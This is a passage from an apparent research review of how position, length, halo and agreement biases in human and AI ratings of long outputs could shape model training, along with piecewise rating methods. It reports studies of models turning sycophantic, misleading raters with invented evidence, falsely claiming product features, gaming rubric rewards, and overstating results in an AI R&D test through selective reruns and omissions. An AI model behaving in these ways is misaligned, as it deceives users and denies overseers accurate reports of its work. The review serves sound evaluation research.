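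He and colleagues don't name the measure behind these scores. It can't be the share of errors found in the whole collection, because GPT-4o-mini found 16.6% of those, more than its score on any of the three parts (0%, 0% and 13.7%). The researchers also didn't test the same error in different positions. Some kinds of error are much easier than others (Qwen3-14B scored 51% on errors of general knowledge and 29% on errors of financial reasoning), so the ends of documents may have contained easier ones.

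The three studies disagree partly because noticing an error is different from using it in a judgment. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave models pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. When a model wrongly called both notes faulty, the evidence it cited for the note with the error pointed to the real error 70% of the time on average. In those cases, the model had located the error but still couldn't tell the notes apart.

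Listing errors in a financial document mainly tests whether a model notices them, while judging an answer also depends on how serious the model considers each error. GPT-4o can therefore be good at detecting errors at the end of a long response but react less to an interruption at the end of a chain of reasoning, because the reasoning has already reached its conclusion by then. All the models in these position tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may show different patterns.

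### Labels, training pairs or architecture

None of these studies measured where human readers notice errors. The classifier's higher accuracy near the end resembles the extra weight that people gave to late turns in some of the conversation studies, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Length seems to affect people and GPT-4o differently. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), the estimated chance that people correctly rejected a wrong AI answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones, whereas GPT-4o got steadily worse with length.

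One possible cause is the way a classifier produces its score. As Zang (2025) explains in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, it normally uses only the last token:

$$r = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_L$$

Here **h**_L is the list of numbers the network computes at the last token, and **w** is a list of learned weights. Each token can draw on everything before it, so **h**_L can in principle summarise the whole text. But *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models gave the most attention to the current token and its near neighbours.

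Zang trained a reward model on a public set of preferences and then hid more and more of each test sequence, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed stable at first and fell sharply only after 80% of the sequence was hidden. The stable stretch may partly reflect the length of the prompts rather than strong recency, because each sequence begins with a prompt that is the same for both answers, and hiding it removes nothing that distinguishes them. Using the last token can't fully explain position effects in general, because GPT-4o also starts writing its verdict from the last token of its input, yet did well on errors at the beginning.

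*Long-form RewardBench* suggests another cause. The two sequences in a training pair share an instruction and differ only after it, so a classifier may learn to concentrate on the later part. This could explain why a classifier neglects the instruction, but it explains less well why errors late in an 8,000-token response are easier to detect than early ones, since both come after the instruction.

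Results from shortened training data also count against this explanation. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the opening part of each answer. One set of preference data came from Skywork, which also made the classifier in the planted-error test. On a standard benchmark, a model trained on the first 40% of each answer in that data scored 76.4%, and one trained on the full answers scored 75.9%. With answers written and ranked by people, the scores were 69.9% and 70.1%.

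The totals are similar, but accuracy changed a lot in some categories. With the Skywork data, it fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat and rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning. Qi and colleagues also didn't train a model on the later parts alone, which might have worked just as well. Still, the openings of these answers clearly contain much of the information a reward model needs, so it doesn't have to rely on endings to learn from the training pairs.

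The third cause is that language models tend to make poor use of the middle of a long text. Researchers first measured this "lost in the middle" effect by moving a relevant document around within a long input. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the tendency exists before any training. If an untrained network has *H* layers and each token simply averages all tokens up to and including itself, the influence on the last token of text at position *x* (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end) has the density

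$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, every position has equal influence. With two, the first third of the text has 70% of the influence, the middle third 24% and the last third 6%, because early tokens also feed into many of the later tokens that the last token averages. Real networks also have residual connections, which carry each token's own information directly from layer to layer. These give the last token a large influence, so influence is high at both ends of the text.

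Chowdhury found this shape in an untrained 24-layer network, and pretraining on ordinary text didn't remove it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also derive profiles of position bias that are often high at both ends. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that the bias towards early positions grows with depth, though some methods of encoding word order partly offset it. Chowdhury also cites earlier work that reduced the bias by subtracting the purely positional part of a model's attention, which significantly improved the model's use of the middle.

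This explanation fits GPT-4o's results on long responses and, roughly, the averages for financial documents. It fits the classifier less well, because a classifier built on such a network should also do well at the beginning of a text. The theory also predicts extra influence only for the last token, not the last thousand, although training may spread that influence to earlier tokens. Chowdhury acknowledges that influence inside a network is not the same as accuracy in finding errors. But because networks not trained on human ratings already favour some positions, a reward model's position bias is not in itself evidence that its raters had one.

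### A test with known position weights

Researchers could separate the causes by training the same model on different sets of labels whose position weights they had chosen. They could use six-section reports like those in the proposed experiment with human raters and plant errors at random, so that each section has a known quality and pairs differ equally often at every position. A program would then calculate each report's overall rating from a set of weights and use the Bradley-Terry formula to choose a winner. One set of labels would weight the sections equally, another would favour the first section and a third would favour the last.

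After training a separate copy of the model on each set, the researchers would move one error through new reports and record how much the score drops at each position. Dividing each drop by the sum of all six gives the learned weight ŵ*ₚ*. As a first approximation,

$$\hat w_p = \rho\, w_p + (1-\rho)\, c_p$$

where *wₚ* is the weight in the labels, *cₚ* is the weight that the model tends to give position *p* whatever the labels, and ρ is how closely it follows the labels. If ρ is 1, the model inherits all its position weights from the labels, and if ρ is 0, it inherits none.

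Suppose the last section has a weight of 0.30 in one set of labels and 0.10 in another, and the models trained on them give it 0.34 and 0.18. The gap is 0.20 between the labels and 0.16 between the models, so ρ is 0.8. The built-in weight *c* is then 0.50, and a model trained on evenly weighted labels should give the last section about 0.23 instead of 0.17. In this example, the model follows its labels closely but still adds a bias toward the last section.

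With enough data, a flexible model should learn almost any set of weights, so a built-in bias may appear only when labels are scarce or when the test reports are longer than the training ones. The researchers should vary both. They could also change one part of the training at a time:

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Labels favour the first section instead of the last | The learned weights move towards the start (inherited bias) |
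| The score uses an average over all tokens | The advantage of late errors shrinks (last-token scoring) |
| Training pairs differ only in their early sections | The model becomes better at detecting early errors (training pairs) |
| The model's attention is corrected for position | Errors in the middle become easier to detect (poor attention to the middle) |

Averaging over tokens is a small change to the design. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that scores several responses at once. The paper already compares averaging with using the last token, but to improve the model rather than to study position.

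Another method tracks the score as the text unfolds. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes that a reward model's output partway through a response should be the expected final score. The final score is then the sum of the changes at each token, which show where the expected score rose or fell. These changes don't measure how much weight each position carries, because if a weak opening predicts a weak ending, the drop at the opening includes the expected effect of both.

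Once researchers know ρ and *c*, they can train the same model on human ratings of the same reports and calculate the raters' own weights from the model's. In the example above, if that model gave the last section a weight of 0.30, the raters' own weight would be (0.30 − 0.2 × 0.50)/0.8, or 0.25. The human ratings would need to match the artificial labels in number and in random error, since both can affect ρ. The experiment with human raters would independently check the 0.25.

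## Behaviours that biased ratings could reward

If raters give extra weight to endings, openings or one striking passage, training on their ratings should push models to put their best work in those places. Several common habits of AI models fit this prediction. But each also has an explanation that doesn't involve rater bias, and models pick up habits from AI judges and from the human writing they first train on, as well as from raters. Attributing a habit to biased ratings requires evidence that raters favour it more than it deserves and that training on their ratings makes it more common.

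### Closing summaries and confident last lines

Chatbot answers often end with a neat recap. Recency and the peak-end rule would both reward this, because both give extra weight to the ending, and a recap makes the ending polished. The closest evidence that ratings favour polished endings comes from the friendly goodbye in the Alexa study and the cheerful final screens in the vocabulary app, but neither was a summary of a long text.

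Closing summaries have a strong explanation that doesn't involve rater bias. They help readers who skimmed the report or lost track of it, and the essays and reports that models learn from usually end with a conclusion. Moving the summary to the top could help decide between this explanation and bias. Readers who find the summary useful should like it at least as much there, because it tells them what to look for. If raters simply overweight endings, they would rate the report lower after the move, because an ordinary passage would then come last.

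A confident last line could benefit from the halo effect as well as from its position, since workers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without new data, that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and that models trained on their choices therefore default to assertion.

An experiment by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, suggests that biased ratings could also reward behaviours indirectly. They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model. With the ordinary reward, the model's expressed confidence and accuracy did not change. When they added a penalty for long answers, the answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. The penalty apparently shifted the training pressure from length to confidence.

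So training on a learned reward doesn't always make a model more confident, though this evidence comes from only one pairing of model and reward. The last line may play a special role, but that is still only a prediction. Most readers also want a clear final answer when the model is right, so the warning sign would be last lines that become firmer during training without the answers becoming more accurate.

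### Flattering openings and sycophancy

An opening that praises the question or promises a thorough answer could create a good first impression that influences how raters judge the rest. It could also be ordinary politeness, or a useful guide to what follows. Most research on flattery looks at sycophancy anywhere in the answer rather than at openings in particular.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when users said they liked it or had written it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy could fall even when users only hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, by up to 27% in Llama 2.

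To find out whether raters reward agreement with the user, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human choices between pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. No single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The raters' preference for agreement was therefore modest, but optimising a model on such ratings can still make it agree with users almost all the time.

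Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed and an accurate one that explained the mistake. They tended to prefer the accurate answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on human choices, scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction in 45% of the hardest cases. It also scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time, though this may mostly be because it favours answers that explain something. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 drafts.

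Two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning with this reward model. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two forms decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour sycophantic answers. For each prompt in which a user pushed a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This is good evidence that a reward model's scores predict how behaviour will change, but it doesn't show how much of the preference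 for agreement came from human raters.

Their theory also explains why a model doesn't necessarily become more sycophantic when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so blatantly wrong that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than the correction's because the Bradley-Terry formula weights lopsided defeats heavily.

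In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters favour agreement when it is wrong. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, scored how strongly each response endorsed the user's claims. The table covers three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, which is Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data; Chatbot Arena, which holds votes from Arena's visitors; and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries. The "gap" is how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

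| Data | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference appears where agreement is right, as with valid factual claims. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference is large for invalid moral claims. The figures for individual kinds of claim are less certain because some may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points.

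Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, as Arena's visitors do, because they are more likely to share its mistake. The result for moral claims fits this idea. But the overall gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only played the user's role, so these data are inconclusive.

Human ratings are only one source of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased it by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without further training. In another experiment, they trained a small model with AI judges whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down. They had deliberately picked values likely to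 cause this problem, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### One showpiece passage, and weak spots in the middle

Under the peak-end rule, one standout passage can raise the rating of an otherwise thin answer, much as it helped the uneven answer B beat the solid answer A. A single good moment also went with a higher rating for the diary companion, which pleased users by picking up their references to earlier conversations, though in that case the higher rating may have been justified.

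Concentrating effort can also be the right choice, since a reader with one pressing question may be better served by one deep section than by six shallow ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examines biases in preference models, includes rewriting instructions that could help test for a peak effect. One instruction is to write an overview that touches on many aspects without detail, and its counterpart is to go deeper on the most relevant aspect at about the same length. Researchers could give raters both versions of answers to questions that need every part covered. If raters still preferred the version with one deep passage, a peak effect would be a plausible reason.

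A model could also earn more reward by putting weak material where it lowers ratings least. With the uneven position weights used earlier, an error in the second passage reduces the reward by a third as much as the same error in the last. Training could select for this placement even if the model has no plan to hide errors. It could also select for placing caveats there, if raters dislike them. People lost more trust in the banking chatbot when it failed late, and GPT-4o detected fewer errors in the middle of long responses than at either end, so human raters and AI judges might both penalise errors in the middle too lightly.

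Errors in the middle of an answer are weak evidence that biased ratings caused them. In a six-passage report, four of the passages are neither first nor last, so two-thirds of randomly placed errors would fall there. Caveats would also be mostly in the middle, because they belong next to the claims they qualify and most claims are there. A better test would compare the share of claims that are wrong at each position before and after training on ratings. If the ratings were biased, the middle would be expected to get worse relative to the ends.

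### Added length

Longer answers can win because a rater who treats passages as points for or against an answer gives credit for every decent extra passage. Length is also easy to compare when a rater is too tired to read closely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that tired raters fall back on the rule that longer is better, and that a reward model then exploits this shortcut.

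This is presented as an argument rather than a measurement, but even a minority of tired raters could matter. If they made 20% of the comparisons and always chose the longer answer, it would win 60% of the time against an equally good shorter one. The reward model would then learn a score difference of about 0.41, which is three times the shift from reading order in the HelpSteer2-Preference data.

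The link between preference data and answer length is well documented. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and found a strong correlation between score and length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had produced in chat models.

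That result shows how much of the measured improvement could be due to length, but the extra words may still have been useful. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, and that detailed answers tend to be longer. Adjusting scores for length removes credit for padding, but also for any analysis that needed the space. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), AI-written peer reviews of research papers scored 0.65 points higher than human ones, but only 0.17 higher after such an adjustment.

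Researchers now often correct for length in both training and evaluation. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, controlling for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, raised its agreement with Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. AlpacaEval's AI judge had apparently favoured long answers more than Arena's voters did. But a correction can cause new problems, as when a length penalty made Lamparth and colleagues' model overconfident. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

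Newer models can still be wordy. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI mental-health support, compared patients played by psychologists with the same patients played by GPT-5 Chat. Without instructions on format, the model wrote messages almost ten times as long as the psychologists' messages. The 12 models tested as therapists averaged below 4 out of 6 and were particularly weak in a category that includes verbosity. An AI judge gave those scores, though it agreed with psychologists about as well as psychologists agreed with each other.

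### Answers that convince without being correct

Raters who can't check an answer have to go by how convincing it sounds, so training can reward persuasion instead of accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people whether the results were correct. People judging the story answers had three minutes and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read.

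After training, people accepted 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers about stories and 14 points more of the programs, although correctness barely improved. When the reward came from a model trained on Arena votes, people accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers about stories, up from 46.7%. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the story experiment. The reward model never received the story, so it couldn't determine which answer was right. The model in training received an excerpt too short to answer 86–88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer Llama model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer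 model but the original inputs, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only the version with the Arena reward, without the human part of the experiment.

Wen and colleagues said that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. They have a point, because raters who score a research report without opening its sources are in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the story. They can't reward accuracy they haven't checked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training with well-informed feedback, but it shows what can happen when feedback contains almost no information about correctness.

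In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained for immediate user satisfaction. In one test, a small Llama model acted as a shopping assistant for users who could see only the prices. When the model had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature a user wanted, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the model had information that the product lacked the feature, it still made this claim in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after.

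Part of the change was a general shift towards saying yes, since true positive claims also rose, from 87.5% to 97.8%. But Liang and colleagues compared the claims with the probabilities the model gave when asked about the feature, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them. The reward was deliberately short-sighted, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary ratings. But a thumbs up at the end of a chat is a similar signal, because users usually give it before they find out whether the advice was good.

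### Final reports on an agent's own work

An AI agent's report comes at the end of a long task and may be the only part that a busy rater reads. The rating would then depend only on the report, so one that oversells poor work could score as well as an honest report on good work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes overselling of this kind in a test by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method invented by humans, after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments, which let luck raise their scores. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

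Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Although the methods had little effect, both write-ups described them in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by adapting the human method, which was probably in its training data. It did not mention where the method came from.

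Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much the inflated results reflect intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour. One possible cause is that raters reward impressive reports. Training may also have rewarded high scores regardless of how the models obtained them, and the models may have imitated research papers, whose writers also like to present their work favourably. Some omissions may be innocent, since any short report has to leave out most of the work. To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks. Raters of the first copy would see only its final reports, while raters of the second would also see the full record of its work. If only the first copy learned to overstate its results, the ratings would be the likely cause.

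### How far each behaviour has been traced to ratings

| Behaviour | Bias that would reward it | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added length | Credit for every extra passage; tired raters' shortcuts | Observed and traced to ratings | Reward models trained on human choices score longer answers higher, though some of the length is useful |
| Agreeing with the user | Halo effect; raters who share the user's mistake | Observed and partly traced to ratings | Human choices favour agreement modestly, and other stages of training and user profiles add to it |
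| Convincing but wrong answers | Halo effect in raters who can't check | Observed, cause unknown | One experiment had a faulty set-up, and another rewarded immediate satisfaction on purpose |
| Overstated final report | Weight on the ending; raters who skip the work itself | Observed, cause unknown | Epoch AI's test recorded the reports but not their effect on raters |
| Polished closing summary | Recency; peak-end rule | Observed, cause unknown | Common in everyday use, and helpful to readers |
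| Confident last line | Recency; halo effect | Only predicted | Evidence on confidence doesn't single out the last line |
| Flattering or promising opening | Primacy; halo effect | Only predicted | Evidence on flattery doesn't single out the opening |
| One showpiece passage in a thin answer | Peak-end rule | Only predicted | Follows from findings on memorable moments |
| Errors or caveats in mid-text | Low weight on the middle | Only predicted | Most claims are in the middle anyway |

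## Rating a long output piece by piece

When people give one overall rating, they decide how much each part of the output counts, usually without noticing that they do. In piecewise rating, the designers of the task make this decision. They divide the output into units such as sentences, claims or turns, ask raters to judge each unit separately, and combine the judgments by a rule fixed in advance. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

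$$R = v_1\hat q_1 + v_2\hat q_2 + \dots + v_n\hat q_n, \qquad v_1 + \dots + v_n = 1$$

Here *q̂ᵢ* is the rater's judgment of unit *i*, and *vᵢ* is the weight the designers think that unit should have. These weights are written out, so anyone can object to them, whereas the weights behind an overall rating are implicit and researchers have to estimate them.

In the invented example of Reports A and B, raters who give endings too much weight usually choose A because its last part is strong. If the same raters judge each part correctly and the formula weights the parts equally, B scores higher. But the formula can't remove a halo effect, which distorts the separate judgments.

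Piecewise rating also shows that raters weigh qualities differently, which a choice between two reports can't show on its own. Hwang and colleagues compared experts' overall rankings of reports with the same experts' scores for separate qualities. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims.

### Clause by clause in LongEval

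*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison of the two methods on longer texts. It first surveyed 162 summarisation papers whose datasets had summaries averaging at least 150 words. Of these, 101 reported no human evaluation and 17 evaluated only short summaries. In 37 of the other 44, people judged the whole summary at once, and in 6 they judged smaller units. Only 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

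Krishna and colleagues then had people rate the same 120 summaries in both ways. The summaries were of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, and averaged a little over 200 words. Raters judged only faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supported the summary. Three people rated each whole summary, on a scale from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 1 to 5 for the articles. Three people also marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale.

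| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause-level ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. If one person's judgment of a clause has a random error of 30 points, the average over 20 clauses has an error of only 6.7 points. Raters also use a 1-to-100 scale in different ways, whereas "80% of clauses supported" means the same to everyone. The small spread seems to be informative, and not just a result of clause-level scores hardly varying between summaries. Clause-level ratings also gave more precise correlations with automatic measures of quality, which compressing the scores would not have done. For the biomedical summaries, the average uncertainty in these correlations was 0.15 instead of 0.35.

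Better agreement doesn't prove less bias, because raters can share a bias. Both methods ranked each dataset's three summary writers in the same order, with people ahead of the two models. Ranking only three writers is a coarse test, but it gives no sign that the whole-summary ratings were biased rather than just noisier.

Krishna and colleagues didn't analyse position, but they released their data, so researchers could test whether unsupported clauses in the story summaries lowered the overall rating more when they came late. Separate groups rated the clauses and the whole summaries, so this test would avoid one weakness of the chatbot regressions, in which the same person gave both ratings. Raters might still have good reasons to give late clauses more weight.

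Raters don't need to judge every clause. When Krishna and colleagues kept a random half of the clauses, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, which means roughly 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries kept their order (the paper's abstract quotes only the 0.89). Some of this agreement is automatic, because the half-scores reuse half of the same judgments. Using half the clauses also increased the spread between raters by 30–40%. For the biomedical articles, raters who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer agreed with each other less than raters who scored each summary as a whole.

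### Judging turns or whole conversations

Smith and colleagues, whose regression suggested that late turns weigh more, also compared several ways of rating chatbots. In one, a worker chose between two bots' replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. In another, a worker read two finished conversations and chose the better bot. The regression used the study's marks for single replies and its final scores. The researchers expected one bot to be best, and the table shows how often it beat three rivals on the preference question.

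| Rival | Choice at each turn | Choice between whole conversations | Marks for single replies | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, not fine-tuned on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| Same bot with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller bot | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

Choices at each turn were much better at separating the fine-tuned bot from the untuned one. The fine-tuned bot won most of turns 2 to 6 in 93% of conversations, and it won 82% of those turns overall. If the five choices were independent, an 82% chance of winning each would give it a majority 96% of the time, so taking the majority can account for the rise from 82% to 93%.

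Even 82% is well above 70%, but the workers who chose at each turn were also taking part in the conversation, while the others were reading conversations they hadn't joined. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone in the middle of a chat. The advantage may therefore come from taking part rather than from judging each turn.

Choices between whole conversations did as well as per-turn judgments, or better, when the difference was subtle, as with the smaller bot, or built up over many turns, as with reply length. The gaps of 3 and 7 points could be chance, since each per-turn figure comes from only about 40 conversations.

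The last two columns are a fairer comparison because the same workers rated the same conversations both ways. The final score separated the bots better in all three rows, and also when workers rated how human or interesting the bots were. Smith and colleagues first reduced the marks to a pass or fail for each conversation, which discards information and may explain part of the final score's advantage. A suitably weighted average of the marks and the final score needed slightly less data to show a significant difference than the final score alone, and far less than the marks alone.

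These win rates measure sensitivity, not accuracy. If workers simply like long replies, a bot that writes them will also win more often.

### What separate judgments miss

Raters who judge a long output piece by piece can miss faults in the output as a whole. If one section of a report forecasts a growing market and another a shrinking one, each with a sound citation, a rater who checks the claims one at a time will pass both. Poor organisation is also hard to see in a single paragraph.

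*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge on 119 research reports that had been deliberately improved, worsened or changed without affecting their quality. The judge recognised 15% of the improvements when it scored each version separately against fixed criteria, and 80% when it could also compare the two versions. For edits aimed at readability, its accuracy rose from 24% with separate scores to 84% with comparisons. Much of the gain may come from seeing the versions side by side, so this is only indirect evidence that judging parts misses qualities of the whole.

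Giving every claim equal weight is also a choice, and often a poor one. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people label 1,913 claims from AI answers to Japanese questions. Only 25% of the claims directly answered the question. One answer wrongly stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. If such an answer also contained ten correct claims, it would score 91% with equal weights.

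The choice of weights may matter less for averages over many answers than for the score of a single answer, which it could change a great deal. In Niwa and colleagues' data, 22% of checkable claims were false among both direct answers and supplementary claims, so changing the weights would barely move the overall error rate.

The right weights also depend on what readers need. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024), people ranked summaries of news articles. StableLM, a small open model, beat GPT-4 in 21% of comparisons when people ranked by general preference, but in 76% when they ranked by how well the summaries captured the main details.

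Judging one piece at a time could also produce recency effects, as the belief-adjustment model predicts. If raters give only a verdict on each piece, the formula that combines the verdicts sets each piece's weight, so recency can't change it. Recency can still affect the overall score if the same raters give one after marking the pieces. Contrast with the previous piece could also change the verdict on the current one.

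### Claims and criteria in research reports

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes a general move from single scores to rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria. Agreement can be very high when raters judge only whether a report contains something. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators with PhD-level expertise marked whether reports stated particular pieces of knowledge. Across 3,695 judgments, their agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lv and colleagues' raters, who chose between whole reports, reached only 0.41.

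These tasks are too different to show that smaller units cause better agreement. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked single claims in AI news reports had agreement scores of only 0.47 and 0.39 on a similar measure. They could reasonably disagree, for instance, about whether the evidence supported a claim about what "most states" openly say. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that people marking students' answers disagreed on most of the economics criteria but agreed more on overall performance.

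Experts can also be wrong about single claims in their own field. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked experts to check 40 important or risky claims from each AI research report. They hid 143 test claims among these and planted errors in 120 of them. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Someone who rejected every test claim would have scored 84% if any kind of rejection counted as correct.

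The experts did much better when they reviewed evidence from AI fact-checkers. After one round, they had corrected 32 of their verdicts on the test claims and changed 4 from right to wrong. Two more rounds with stronger checkers brought their accuracy to 90.9%. Raters can see where to look when a report is split into claims, but they still need good evidence and enough time to use it.

Wu and colleagues tested whether fixed criteria help an AI judge predict which of two reports people prefer. On 80 pairs, the judge matched 77.5% of people's choices with only criteria for single reports, 82.5% with criteria for comparing reports, and 86.25% with both. When the researchers simply asked the judge which report was better, it matched 83.75%, only two pairs fewer than with both kinds of criteria.

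Human choices are also a flawed standard here, because a method that removes a bias people share will match their choices less often. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that splitting an overall judgment into criteria didn't reliably bring AI judges closer to human raters. Agreement tended to fall when the criteria were combined under strict rules, such as counting one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion.

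### When a model learns the checklist

A rubric that works for grading can fail as a training reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using rubrics and a fairly accurate AI grader. Three stronger AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

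On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% went to checks for errors and unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

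The rule for combining ratings can also cause damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical training in which each criterion added points to the reward, so the model could make up for a missed decision by adding easy advice. The trained model's rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether it stated an urgent referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

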